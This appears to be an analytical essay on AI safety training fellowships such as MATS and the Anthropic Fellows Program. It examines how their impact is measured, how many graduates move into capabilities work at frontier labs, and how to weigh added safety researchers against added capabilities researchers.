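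The estimated cost of bringing someone into AI safety can depend heavily on whether they would have entered the field anyway. One online AI safety course took 342 people at £440 each, or about £150,000 in all. Afterwards 105 participants began working on AI safety, but an evaluation of the course attributed only 20 of these moves to it. The other 85 people were already interested in such careers, and the course sped up their entry. The cost per person who entered the field is about £1,400 if all 105 are counted and £7,500 if only the 20 are. The figure of 20 is itself a judgement, because nobody observed what similar people did without the course.

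### Comparing fellows with people who just missed out

Most programmes turn away far more applicants than they admit, so they could compare their graduates with similar people who did not take part. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programmes, audited 17 of them, including MATS, ARENA, SPAR, LASR Labs, BlueDot and Astra. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one published its full cost per outcome.

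Programmes gave little explanation for their boldest figures. LASR Labs claimed in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it had published no impact report. BlueDot said a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but it didn't define such roles or say how many graduates it had. Talos, a policy fellowship, gave a count of 58 out of 83 alumni in an appeal for donations. Kairos had just raised $50 million based on what it called a shallow retrospective, which covered around 80 people.

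Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. Suppose a programme scores its applicants and admits everyone above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below it should be almost equally able and keen, so without the programme their careers would probably have been similar. If more of the admitted group work in AI safety 18 months later, the programme is the most likely cause. The full version of this method, a regression discontinuity design, plots the outcome against the application score on both sides of the cutoff and measures the jump at the cutoff.

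It works only if scores near the cutoff are mostly noise, and some evidence suggests they are. A senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior safety researchers and later revisited the ratings. The average score barely moved, but the changes in individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two people who turned out best had initial ratings of "somewhat above average" and "below average".

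The comparison matters at least as much for the critics' worry as for the supporters' claim. If 80 of 100 fellows end up in safety research and 10 in capabilities research, the programme can report 8 safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, but its effect depends on what applicants who narrowly missed a place do.

| What 100 near-misses do | Effect of the programme per 100 fellows |
|---|---|
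| 60 safety, 5 capabilities | 20 more in safety, 5 more in capabilities |
| 60 safety, 10 capabilities | 20 more in safety, no change in capabilities |
| 60 safety, 15 capabilities | 20 more in safety, 5 fewer in capabilities |

In the top row, the programme adds only four safety researchers for each additional capabilities researcher. In the bottom row, it keeps people out of capabilities research, the opposite of what critics claim. Nobody knows which row describes a real fellowship. Applicants who narrowly miss a place at MATS are strong enough to have other options in machine learning, including some at the labs.

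The obstacle is sample size. If 70% of admitted applicants and 50% of near-misses went into safety work, a simple comparison would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ARENA admits about 30 people per round and LASR 12 to 16. Detecting a rise in capabilities work from 5% to 10% would take more than 400 people in each group, and a regression discontinuity design would need even more. Programmes would therefore have to pool their records, as Thomas-Walters recommends, and use the same definitions.

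The design would also need to be adapted for MATS, because its mentors choose their own fellows and there is no single cutoff score. An analyst could instead compare the last candidate each mentor accepted with the first one they turned down.

A staff member at ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, raised a harder objection. They said they run a programme for 15 people mainly for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. A study of people near the cutoff would not examine those three. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may change their careers least. That is plausible, but if a programme speeds up an exceptional person's career by a year, most of its value could still come from that person. The near-miss comparison is better evidence on whether a fellowship should grow from 100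 places to 120 than on whether it should exist.

Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place can also mislead in both directions. Some of those applicants will get into another fellowship, so a study of MATS alone would compare it with the next-best programme and understate what the pipeline as a whole achieves. The study could also overstate the effect, because a fellow may win a job that one of the rejected applicants would otherwise have got. It would then record one more safety researcher among the fellows and one fewer among the rejected applicants, though the field had gained nobody.

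To detect that, someone has to ask employers who else they were considering and what they would have done without the successful candidate. Thomas-Walters found that only 80,000 Hours came close to doing this. It reported 15 placements in which the employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

Another commenter suggested choosing between the best applicants by lottery. Kidd objected that MATS can't make volunteer mentors take fellows they didn't choose, and that a weaker cohort would be too great a loss when AI may be only a few years from matching human abilities. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up what past applicants went on to do. Kidd also said that MATS exists mainly to get talented people into safety careers faster. The same comparison can test whether it does, by measuring how long each group took to find a first safety job.

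Better evidence on MATS may already exist. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has investigated the programme's impact in detail several times but has not published the results. A smaller donor could ask to see them before paying for a new study. In response to the audit, ML4Good published its own impact assessment and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

### Where graduates work

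Destination data record graduates' employers and the kinds of work they do. Without a comparison group, these data can't show what a programme caused, but they can show whether the graduates critics worry about are a handful of people or a large share of every cohort.

In the 2024 survey, 49% of the MATS respondents were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS adds these together to report that 78% were doing alignment work. Only one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) was working on capabilities.

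MATS originally published a figure of 7%, or five people. It then removed two who had not finished the programme in the period the survey covered, and two more who had replied in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Including the two late replies would give 3 of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS said this would misrepresent the results because other alumni had also replied late. That reason is fair, but removing four people cut the headline figure from 7% to 1.4%, so it is weak evidence.

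Going by their own job descriptions, as MATS lists them, only one of the three people was clearly doing capabilities research. That person was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which works on the stage of training that gives a model most of its general abilities. Another did "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic, and the third was at a start-up incubator, working on companies meant to improve AI safety.

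The other big gap is the people who didn't reply. If the 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni in all, and about 85 didn't reply. If a tenth of those 85 did capabilities work, then counting them with the one known case would raise the share to about 6% of all alumni, four times the published figure. If a quarter did, the share would be about 14%. Someone who has left safety research for a pretraining team has less reason to answer a safety charity's survey, and may expect disapproval. But plenty of safety researchers ignore surveys too, so these percentages are not estimates and only illustrate how much non-response could matter.

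Christopher Clay avoided this problem by looking up the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS, the governance fellowship GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of them, around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Clay used AI tools to extract some of the data, judged manually who worked in AI safety, and asked readers to treat the results as a rough indication.

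The 4.5% counts fellows by where they work, whether or not they do capabilities research. A policy adviser or recruiter at OpenAI would be included, while someone building stronger models at a smaller company would not. The figure also averages over very different programmes. Roughly a third of the fellows came from governance, policy and journalism fellowships, whose graduates seldom have the skills for capabilities research. Clay's sample included 218 MATS fellows, and if all 30 people at labs had been among them, the figure for MATS would be nearly 14%. The true figure is presumably lower, but Clay didn't publish a breakdown by programme or by lab.

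Clay did report that 139 of the 647 people (21.5%) had attended more than one fellowship. At ERA, 20% went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% at MATS. A programme whose graduates mostly move on to further training shouldn't get full credit for the jobs they eventually take.

MATS has since published only a success rate. In a 2025 post recruiting for its ninth programme, MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. In an early 2026 post, it gave about 80% for alumni in general. In the 2025 post, MATS also counted more than 200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and several nonprofits combined. MATS did not explain in either post who had classified the jobs or what the other 20% were doing.

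A 2026 comment under Bergal's essay gave a less flattering figure. The commenter, who called MATS's graduates "our alumni", wrote that long-term career data showed 8 of them in safety roles for every 1 in a capabilities role, but gave no counts, dates or definitions. MATS had said in 2024 that it was looking up where each of its alumni worked and would share the results, and the ratio may come from that work. In the discussion of Thomas-Walters's audit, Kidd said that an updated impact analysis was in progress.

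If the 8 to 1 ratio and the 80% figure describe the same people, about 10% of alumni do capabilities work, seven times the share in the 2024 survey. That would be about 45 of the 446 fellows MATS had trained by early 2026. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much harm each of them does.

| Data | People covered | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 of about 157 alumni | Alumni described their own work | 78% alignment, 1.4% capabilities |
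| The same, with two late replies | 74 | As above | 4.1% capabilities |
| Clay | 647 fellows from nine programmes | Profiles, judged by one person | About 4.5% at frontier labs outside safety teams |
| MATS posts, 2025 and 2026 | Pre-2025 graduates, then all alumni | Not stated | About 80% in safety or security |
| MATS comment, 2026 | MATS alumni | Unpublished career data | 8 safety roles per capabilities role |

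### Why the figures disagree

Of the 72 alumni who replied to the 2024 survey, 56 worked in alignment and one in capabilities, a ratio of 56 to 1. Non-response could explain the whole gap between that and 8 to 1, but only if the alumni who didn't reply were very different. If 78% of them also did alignment work, about one in six would have to be in capabilities research, compared with one in 72 respondents.

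Time probably explains part of the difference. The survey covered people about six months to two years after they finished, when 29% were doing independent research, which is often temporary and dependent on short grants. One respondent had found living on such grants too stressful and, after years of applying for safety jobs, was beginning to doubt the point of it. By 2026 many of the independent researchers must have found something more permanent, and frontier labs had been hiring heavily. The later figures also include newer cohorts, who may have been better prepared for lab work.

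The survey's ratio also depends on definitions. Leaving out the independent researchers, on the grounds that nobody had yet hired them, lowers it from 56 to 1 to 35 to 1. Also counting all three people who chose the capabilities label lowers it to about 12 to 1, which isn't far from 8 to 1, using nearly the same replies that gave 56 to 1.

The largest choice of definition is how to classify safety staff at the labs. MATS told a reader who asked that these staff had generally put themselves under alignment in the survey, and that some had chosen capabilities as well. Clay left them out of the 4.5%, and the comment with the 8 to 1 ratio doesn't show how they were classified. A funder who doubts that these jobs count as successes can't subtract them from the 78% or the 80%, because MATS hasn't published how many there are.

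Not everyone would sort the same job the same way, either. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said that fundamentally "all safety work is capabilities work", and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. The categories can still be useful, since an interpretability researcher and a pretraining engineer do very different work each day. But a ratio depends on who sorted the jobs, and a programme sorting its own graduates has an interest in the result.

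For now, a funder considering MATS could reasonably assume that about one in ten graduates will do capabilities work. That figure is shaky, but it is the most recent and comes from an organisation with no reason to exaggerate the problem. The 1.4% figure is too old and depends too much on who replied. The share is probably much lower for a governance fellowship and could be higher for an engineering bootcamp like ARENA, but none of these datasets gives a separate figure for such bootcamps.

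### What a funder should ask programmes to record

Much of this uncertainty would disappear if programmes kept one row for each applicant they admitted or narrowly rejected, with the following columns.

| Column | What to record | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Cohort, decision, and score or mentor's ranking | Identifies a comparison group |
| Plan without the programme | The job, degree or offer the person expected to take, recorded before the decision | Avoids relying on memory afterwards |
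| Other programmes | Names and dates | Stops several funders claiming the same career |
| Employer | Name at 6, 18 and 36 months, with "unknown" kept in the total | Shows later moves and exposes missing data |
| Team and role | For example, interpretability, pretraining or policy | Separates safety staff from others at the same lab |
| Kind of work | Safety research, capabilities research, both or neither | Keeps mixed jobs visible |
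| First safety job | Start date and who pays the salary | Measures any speeding up and the cost to other donors |
| Employer's alternative | Whom they would have hired otherwise, if anyone | Shows whether the field gained a person |
| Evidence | Survey, public profile or employer, and who classified the job | Lets an outsider check the result |

The team column matters most for checking the critics' worry. Without it, "works at Anthropic" could describe someone testing models for deception or someone making the next model more capable, and a programme can count both as successes.

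Someone outside the programme should classify the jobs, ideally without knowing who was admitted, and the programme should settle its definitions before anyone looks at the results. Applicants need to consent to this use of their data, which future applicants can do by ticking a box on the application form. A cohort may include only one or two capabilities researchers, and colleagues could easily identify them, so the programme should publish totals and give individual records only to the analyst. The work is manageable even for a small programme because most of the outcomes are visible on public profiles. Clay covered more than 600 people as part of a summer project.

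## Why strong candidates end up at frontier labs

Fellows who want to stay in safety research have few early-career jobs to choose from outside the labs. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the staff they needed. A major obstacle for technical organisations, even when they had money for salaries, was a shortage of senior people who could supervise juniors.

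One senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the guidance gets worse. Organisations therefore look for people who need little guidance, usually experienced researchers who can choose their own problems and contribute straight away. They also rely heavily on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from a colleague who has. A fellowship gives candidates a chance to earn such a recommendation, but some employers told MATS that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.

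AI tools may be hurting juniors' job prospects. Interviewees said senior engineers got far more out of coding agents than juniors did, because juniors often accepted badly designed code that someone later had to rewrite. The interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

MATS presents all this as a synthesis of impressions, and it benefits if people believe that employers need fellowships to find staff. The shortage of supervisors is a less convenient finding for MATS, because it means many good fellows will struggle to find work.

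### Training grows faster than jobs

Ryan Kidd of MATS reports in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that applications from would-be fellows were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year and those from would-be mentors by a factor of 2.2, while the number of working researchers was growing by a factor of only 1.25.

Training places are much easier to add than jobs. A MATS mentor can get by with an hour a week per fellow for 12 weeks, alongside a job at a lab, while an employer has to manage a new hire for years. This helps explain why the number of mentors has grown rapidly despite the shortage of supervisors.

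At Kidd's rates, the number of applicants per working researcher rises by 44% a year and doubles in about two years. That overstates the competition among people worth hiring, since some applicants are unsuitable and others apply year after year. Kidd's growth rate for working researchers is more reliable, because it is close to the 21% annual growth shown in the count of technical safety staff.

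When a safety programme grows faster than hiring at organisations outside the labs, a larger share of its graduates can end up at labs. Suppose, hypothetically, that a programme trains 100 people a year, outside organisations hire 50 of them, and a fifth of the other 50 go to labs. The programme then doubles in size, while outside hiring grows by a quarter, to about 62. That leaves 138 people looking elsewhere, and if a fifth of them go to labs, the labs get 28 people instead of 10, nearly three times as many. This tendency of safety programmes to supply labs with staff is called the lab-funnel effect. A funder who pays for extra places should expect it to be stronger among the extra fellows than among past ones.

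Marius Hobbhahn warned of the problem early in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), guessing that there were between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The low figure counts people who could contribute within a month of being hired. The high figure adds those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring, so much of the gap reflects a shortage of mentoring. Hobbhahn used no formal method, relying on his own hiring round and on people he had seen other organisations reject. He had also just founded Apollo Research, which he said biased him.

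He thought funders would lose little by backing new organisations, even if more than half of them failed. Many of the people these organisations employed would otherwise have no way to work on safety, and some might join capabilities teams at technology companies instead. Plenty of them could already get jobs at Google or Meta. Few would do independent research on a grant, because almost nobody with a family or an established career would take the risk.

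One objection is that new organisations need mentors too. Hobbhahn replied that many capable mentors had comfortable jobs at big labs and little reason to take on newcomers, and that fairly junior people could learn to mentor by doing it. That seems right for people who have managed people elsewhere, but a new organisation full of beginners would probably waste a lot of their time.

Funders may have contributed to the shortage. Kidd complains that grantmakers held back the growth of young organisations, sometimes on purpose. An influential 2022 memo had argued that mass recruitment would lower the quality of the field, and the frontier AI companies then doubled or tripled each year. Hobbhahn suggested that funders had become cautious because some earlier grants had disappointed them. One was a large grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI, which became one of the biggest developers of powerful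 AI. If he is right, the grant that helped build OpenAI later made funders slower to fund alternatives to the labs.

### Fellows who aimed for labs in 2024

A shortage of outside jobs sends people to labs only if the labs will hire them, and in 2024 the labs mostly didn't. MATS ran its spring 2024 extension from April to July with 36 fellows. It later reported that most of them had hoped to join a frontier lab and several had tried, but it could find no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and succeeded.

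About five months after the extension ended, MATS heard from 18 of the 36. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes and three had no work. One had joined a frontier lab in a technical role outside safety.

This is good evidence against the idea that any MATS fellow could easily get a lab job. When they left, most fellows worried about their technical readiness, including the three to five years of engineering experience that top labs asked for. A few were considering whether to wait for a particular lab opening or repeat MATS.

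But the evidence is thin. Only 16 people answered the survey about their plans, and nearly all named an existing organisation as their first or second choice. MATS's category for these answers included technical jobs in capabilities and general engineering, so it isn't clear how many wanted safety jobs at labs. Five months is also a short time to find such a job.

The single lab hire supports the critics' fear that a lab may have room for a safety fellow on another team when its safety team is full, but one person out of 18 is a small share.

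Lab safety teams were still hard to join in late 2025. The people MATS interviewed described two kinds of safety job. Researchers test new ideas, and implementation staff build them into products, where they must reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Labs fill implementation jobs mostly with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. Outside fellows have a better chance at research jobs, especially if they specialise in something like evaluating language models. In January 2026 The Cognitive Revolution still described the field as hard to break into, even though many organisations were hiring.

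The biggest change since 2024 is that labs now run their own fellowships, which let them try people out before offering them a job.

### The labs' own fellowships

The Anthropic Fellows Program is the largest such program with public figures. Anthropic said in autumn 2026 that more than 200 fellows had taken part since early 2025, and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined the company to work full time on safety. If that rate held for all 200, about 70 would have taken safety jobs there in under two years. The number who joined Anthropic in any role may be higher, because the 35% counts only safety jobs.

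Anthropic has given different figures for the hiring rate. In its advert for the May and July 2026 cohorts, it said over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. By the middle of the year, it gave a range of 25 to 50% across cohorts. Offers outnumber acceptances, so these figures are compatible with the 35%.

The contrast with the MATS extension is striking, but the two groups are not comparable. Anthropic chooses its fellows from a very large pool, partly for their interest in a full-time job there. Some of them would have been hired without a fellowship. Four months of work with Anthropic's researchers presumably helps the others get hired, because employers trust direct experience of a candidate most.

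Fellows receive $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing power. Over four months that comes to roughly $127,000 per fellow, before counting mentors' time. If 35% stay, Anthropic spends about $360,000 for each safety researcher it hires, though it also gets research from the fellows who leave. A charity that trains someone who then goes to a lab saves the lab a good deal of money.

In 2026 Anthropic widened the program beyond safety. At the start of the year it described the program's purpose as speeding up safety research and developing research talent, and it looked for people "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". By mid-year it offered five streams: safety, security, economics and societal impacts, machine-learning systems and performance, and reinforcement learning. It had also replaced the phrase about catastrophic risks with a broader one about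 making AI safe and beneficial for society.

Fellows in the reinforcement learning stream may build training tasks related to safety, and may also build tasks that make Anthropic's Claude models more capable in the fellows' areas of expertise. Anthropic calls some of the fellows' projects "capabilities-focused".

All applicants used the same portal, and Anthropic considered them for every stream by default, though they could state preferences. Someone who applied to work on safety could therefore receive an offer from another stream. Anthropic said it was working to separate safety and security applications from capabilities applications in later rounds. For the January 2027 cohort, USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) still listed the systems and reinforcement learning streams alongside the safety stream.

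Constellation, which Coefficient Giving funds, manages the applications and interviews. It also supports the safety and security fellows, while Anthropic directly supports those on capabilities projects. A donor to Constellation might want to know who pays for its work on the shared application process.

OpenAI started its fellowship later and has kept it closer to safety. OpenAI (2026) announced the pilot for outside researchers in April, and it runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*, it pays the same $3,850 a week as Anthropic, with about $15,000 a month in computing credits. The first fellows are still at work, so nobody can yet say how many OpenAI will hire.

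Labs' own training programmes also weaken part of the case against charitable ones. If labs can find and train promising people themselves, fewer of the fellows who join a lab after MATS or ARENA needed that training to get the job. But charitable programmes make their fellows better applicants to the labs' programmes, so charities pay for the first stage of the labs' recruitment.

### Pay and shares

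Pay differs widely between employers even at the trainee stage. Anthropic pays its London fellows £2,310 a week, which is twice the rate at LASR Labs and equivalent to about £120,000 a year. In its advert for *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, the UK AI Security Institute said that most of its offers to staff fell between £65,000 and £145,000. Anthropic therefore pays trainees at a rate in the upper half of the range for government specialists, although the institute also contributes 28.97% of base salary to a pension.

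| Position | Pay | Equivalent for a full year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic fellow, US | $3,850 a week | $200,000 |
| MATS fellow, winter 2027 | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | $77,000, plus housing and meals |
| MATS extension fellow | $7,680 a month | $92,000 |
| MATS resident | $155,000 to $285,000 a year | The same |
| Anthropic fellow, London | £2,310 a week | £120,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute staff | £65,000 to £145,000 a year, plus pension | The same |

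Universities pay even less. In its model, the Center for AI Safety put the full cost of a PhD student at $50,000 a year, a quarter of the Anthropic rate. A fellow who chooses a doctorate over a lab job accepts five years at that level instead of an immediate income several times as high.

Permanent staff at the labs presumably earn much more than fellows. Labs compete with one another on pay, and the nonprofits have little influence on it. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic in a one-sided talent war* that Anthropic's rivals were using very high pay and strict noncompete agreements to keep their best researchers. A nonprofit that wants the same person has to match an offer meant to beat another lab's, or find someone who will accept less.

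Shares widen the pay gap, because charities, universities and governments have none to offer. Anthropic listed at about five times the value Jeff Kaufman assumed in 2025. An employee who held $200,000 of shares at the earlier value would have had about $1 million on paper, ignoring any dilution. New recruits missed that rise, and their own shares could fall. Shares mostly give them a reason to join, but also encourage established staff to stay until they can sell.

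Shares can also appeal to people who don't want the money for themselves. Anthropic lists donation matching for equity among its staff benefits, so a researcher there can work on safety and fund other people's safety work too. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* (2026) raises the worry that the staff of an AI company could become the main source of money for the organisations that are supposed to oversee it.

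It is hard to tell how much pay matters to the people in these programmes. In the MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, so many of them care about things other than pay. But going without pay for three months at 24 is much easier than earning a fraction of the market salary for a decade. Pay probably has more effect on who stays outside the labs than on where people first apply.

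### Computing power and unreleased models

At the fellowship stage, the labs have no real advantage in computing power, since MATS's computing budget for technical fellows is slightly larger than Anthropic's. Lab fellows also don't get to work with secret models. Anthropic's fellows mainly use public models and services, and OpenAI says its fellows will have no access to internal systems.

Permanent safety staff at a lab can study a model before its release, while outsiders depend on what the lab chooses to share. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers said they now had days with a new model instead of the weeks they used to have. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limits, so they can't finish a large evaluation before the release.

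Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Axios that AI companies give outside testers access voluntarily and that testers have to stay on good terms with them. Testing is also getting more expensive. The head of EquiStamp, another testing company, said that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A researcher who wants to do this work properly may reasonably conclude that it would be easier inside a lab.

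The UK AI Security Institute is the main exception. In its job adverts, it offers access to several frontier models before release, ample computing power and freedom from product pressure. It also has more than 100 technical staff. It is one of the few employers outside the labs that can compete with them on access, though it depends on their cooperation and hires mostly in one country.

Many kinds of safety work don't require access to a frontier lab's models or computing power. Researchers can do interpretability on open models, and theory needs little computing power. The access labs offer is most attractive to people who test new models or want to change how a lab trains them.

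### Mentors, reputation and visas

Charitable programmes introduce fellows to lab staff from the first week. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, for example, mentors in one MATS stream in London. During the 2024 extension, MATS took fellows to Google DeepMind's London offices, where they met safety researchers and pitched their projects. These contacts improve the research, but they also mean that the person best placed to vouch for a fellow often works at a lab.

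If employers mainly trust references from people they have worked with, a fellow who spends 12 weeks with a mentor leaves with a reference that carries most weight at the mentor's organisation, whether that is a frontier lab or Redwood. The choice of mentors can therefore affect where fellows end up even if nobody tries to recruit them.

Mentors also change jobs, which gives their former fellows a contact at the new employer. The Cognitive Revolution lists Nicholas Carlini, now at Anthropic, and Arthur Conmy, now at Google DeepMind, among past and present MATS mentors.

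Labs also have prestige, and Anthropic's appeals to people worried about AI, many of whom would turn down a company they thought careless. Joe Carlsmith, who left Coefficient Giving for Anthropic in 2025, wrote that he felt more comfortable joining it than some of its competitors because of its attitude to safety. A lab with a good reputation for safety can therefore hire people who would not join a less trusted one at any salary.

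Status also affects how many jobs exist outside the frontier labs. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that research jobs bring more status and better pay than starting an organisation or running a training programme, so people who could have created places for others become researchers instead. Kidd, who wrote the piece, runs a field-building organisation and admits that this gives him a conflict of interest. He also admits that he has less evidence for his claims than he would like, but his argument fits the shortage of managers that employers described.

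Immigration rules favour large employers, though less so during training. MATS helps fellows get J-1 visas, which the United States grants to exchange visitors. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for its fellows, who must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. For permanent staff, it employs an immigration lawyer and promises to make every reasonable effort to get them visas.

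In the MATS extension survey, between 30 and 50% of respondents raised concerns about visas or location. Some could spend up to six months in London doing independent research, but the usual limit for visitors to the United States was three months. Someone from India who wants to stay in Berkeley needs an employer willing to sponsor them, and a lab may be the only one offering. Programmes that recruit worldwide and train people in Berkeley will often run into this problem.

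### Senior people who moved

Labs have hired senior people from the organisations that fund and oversee safety work, as well as new graduates. When a senior researcher leaves, the field can lose more than that person's own work. If someone who supervises four juniors leaves a nonprofit, it may have to stop hiring juniors until it finds a replacement. The field keeps some of that supervision if the person manages a safety team at the lab or mentors fellows from there, but the junior positions have moved to the lab too.

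Carlsmith is the best documented recent case. He joined Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, at the start of 2019 and later led a team that assessed how seriously the funder should take risks from advanced AI. In November 2025 he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models and the written principles behind it. He thought this might be the most useful thing he could do, and after years of writing about AI development from a distance, he wanted to see it first-hand at a lab. He also said he wasn't sure the decision was right.

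Carlsmith took seriously the objection that Anthropic already had too much of the field's talent. He saw several possible harms: researchers in one place might come to think alike or become less willing to criticise the company, and some would be more useful elsewhere. He accepted adding to the problem because he thought his particular job was worth more at Anthropic than anywhere else. Each person who moves can make the same judgement about their own case, perhaps correctly, and the field can still end up with too many of its best people in one company.

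He also acknowledged that holding Anthropic shares could make him less inclined to push for things that would hurt the company's sales, so he planned to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably. Anthropic agreed that he could write freely about AI in general and would need approval only for writing about his work there.

The funder lost someone whose job was to explain its reasoning in public. Carlsmith said one of his team's aims was to let a thoughtful outsider who didn't trust the staff follow their views on AI and find the mistakes. Other people can do that work, and he may still do some of it, but he can no longer do it independently of the labs.

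Holden Karnofsky's move to Anthropic is a less clear loss. He co-founded Open Philanthropy and helped run it until July 2023, but he left for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, before he went to the lab. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he wrote that he was no longer much involved in grantmaking. Open Philanthropy's announcement, *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, called the news bittersweet and praised him as a manager and mentor. The funder had therefore already replaced him in running the organisation, and Anthropic's offer directly affected Carnegie.

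Governments have lost people with political experience. Rishi Sunak has joined Anthropic, and so has Matt Clifford, whom Sunak hired to shape British AI policy when Sunak was prime minister. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's sovereign AI* argued that the company had gained a lobbyist who could telephone every senior politician and official who mattered, and that British start-ups would now have to compete for public contracts against the man meant to champion them. This opinion piece describes a loss of influence and contacts, but gives no evidence that any safety research stopped.

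None of these cases includes a measure of what the former employer could no longer do. Useful evidence would include how long the post stayed empty, who filled it and which projects the organisation dropped. A funder could ask its grantees for this whenever a senior person leaves. This matters to the funder because a nonprofit that has lost its only experienced supervisor may not be able to take on the graduates the same funder is paying to train.

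Some senior people have left frontier labs to work elsewhere. Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Irving recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that when he left DeepMind he expected to give up technical safety research to advise on policy. Others leave in protest. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. People who leave labs can bring experience that outside organisations badly need, particularly if they are willing to supervise juniors.

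## Weighing added capabilities researchers against added safety researchers

MATS graduates seem to include about one capabilities researcher for every eight safety researchers. To decide whether that is acceptable, a funder has to compare the harm a capabilities researcher does with the good a safety researcher does.

### The break-even ratio

Suppose a programme adds s safety researchers and c capabilities researchers, beyond the people who would have done such work anyway. Let v be the benefit of one added safety researcher and h the harm of one added capabilities researcher. Then:

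net value = s × v − c × h

The programme breaks even when c/s = v/h, where c and s are the numbers of capabilities and safety researchers it adds, v is the good one safety researcher does, and h is the harm one capabilities researcher does. The break-even ratio is v/h. If a safety researcher does five times as much good as a capabilities researcher does harm, the programme does more good than harm as long as it adds fewer than five capabilities researchers for each safety researcher.

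Nobody has measured v/h, but a few people have guessed. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, judged that adding one median MATS scholar to safety work was worth adding 5 to 10 median capabilities researchers. The MATS commenter who reported the 8 to 1 figure in 2026 thought the ratio was probably closer to 100, but that 10 was not unreasonable. Both estimates come from people at MATS.

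| Break-even ratio | Who suggested it | Safety researchers cancelled by one capabilities researcher | Net gain from 8 safety and 1 capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Kidd, low end | 0.2 | 7.8 |
| 10 | Kidd, high end; MATS comment, low end | 0.1 | 7.9 |
| 100 | MATS comment, high end | 0.01 | 7.99 |

On any of these estimates, the capabilities researcher hardly affects the result. The programme fails only if h reaches 8v, meaning one capabilities hire does as much harm as eight safety researchers do good. That is 40 times the harm implied by a ratio of 5, and 800 times the harm implied by a ratio of 100.

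But the 8 to 1 figure doesn't account for what graduates would have done otherwise. The next table shows three guesses about this for 100 fellows, of whom 80 go into safety and 10 into capabilities.

| Without the programme | Added safety researchers | Added capabilities researchers | Harm per capabilities hire at which the programme fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in either field | 80 | 10 | 8v |
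| 60 in safety, 5 in capabilities | 20 | 5 | 4v |
| 75 in safety, nobody in capabilities | 5 | 10 | 0.5v |

The bottom row is a pessimistic guess, since it assumes the programme sends twice as many new people into capabilities as into safety. On Kidd's estimate, the programme is still a net benefit to safety, because ten capabilities researchers offset only one or two of the five safety researchers. A funder who accepts Kidd's range therefore need not worry about ordinary losses to the labs, whatever better data on where participants go might show. Supporters and critics disagree mostly about h.

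A programme can also do more good than harm and still be a poor use of money. A funder can account for the harm by scaling the programme's multiplier by 1 − (c/s) × (h/v). The Center for AI Safety's model gave undergraduate stipends a multiplier of 2 relative to hiring a scientist. If the stipends added one capabilities researcher for every eight safety researchers, the multiplier would fall to 1 when each capabilities researcher did four times as much harm as each safety researcher did good (h = 4v). That is half the harm that would cancel out the programme's benefit. Beyond h = 4v, hiring scientists would be the better use of money, assuming their own work doesn't speed up capabilities.

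### Reasons to expect a high ratio

Kidd gave this estimate because he thought that most capabilities researchers did pointless work, such as image generation, and that safety had more easy problems left to solve.

His first reason is about the median capabilities researcher, but critics worry about graduates who are not typical. The only graduate in MATS's 2024 survey who was clearly doing capabilities work was working on pretraining at Anthropic. If a hire like that does ten times as much to advance AI as the median researcher, Kidd's ratio falls from 5–10 to 0.5–1. A programme that adds eight safety researchers per capabilities researcher would then lose between an eighth and a quarter of its value, a real but tolerable loss, while the programme in the bottom row of the table above would do more harm than good.

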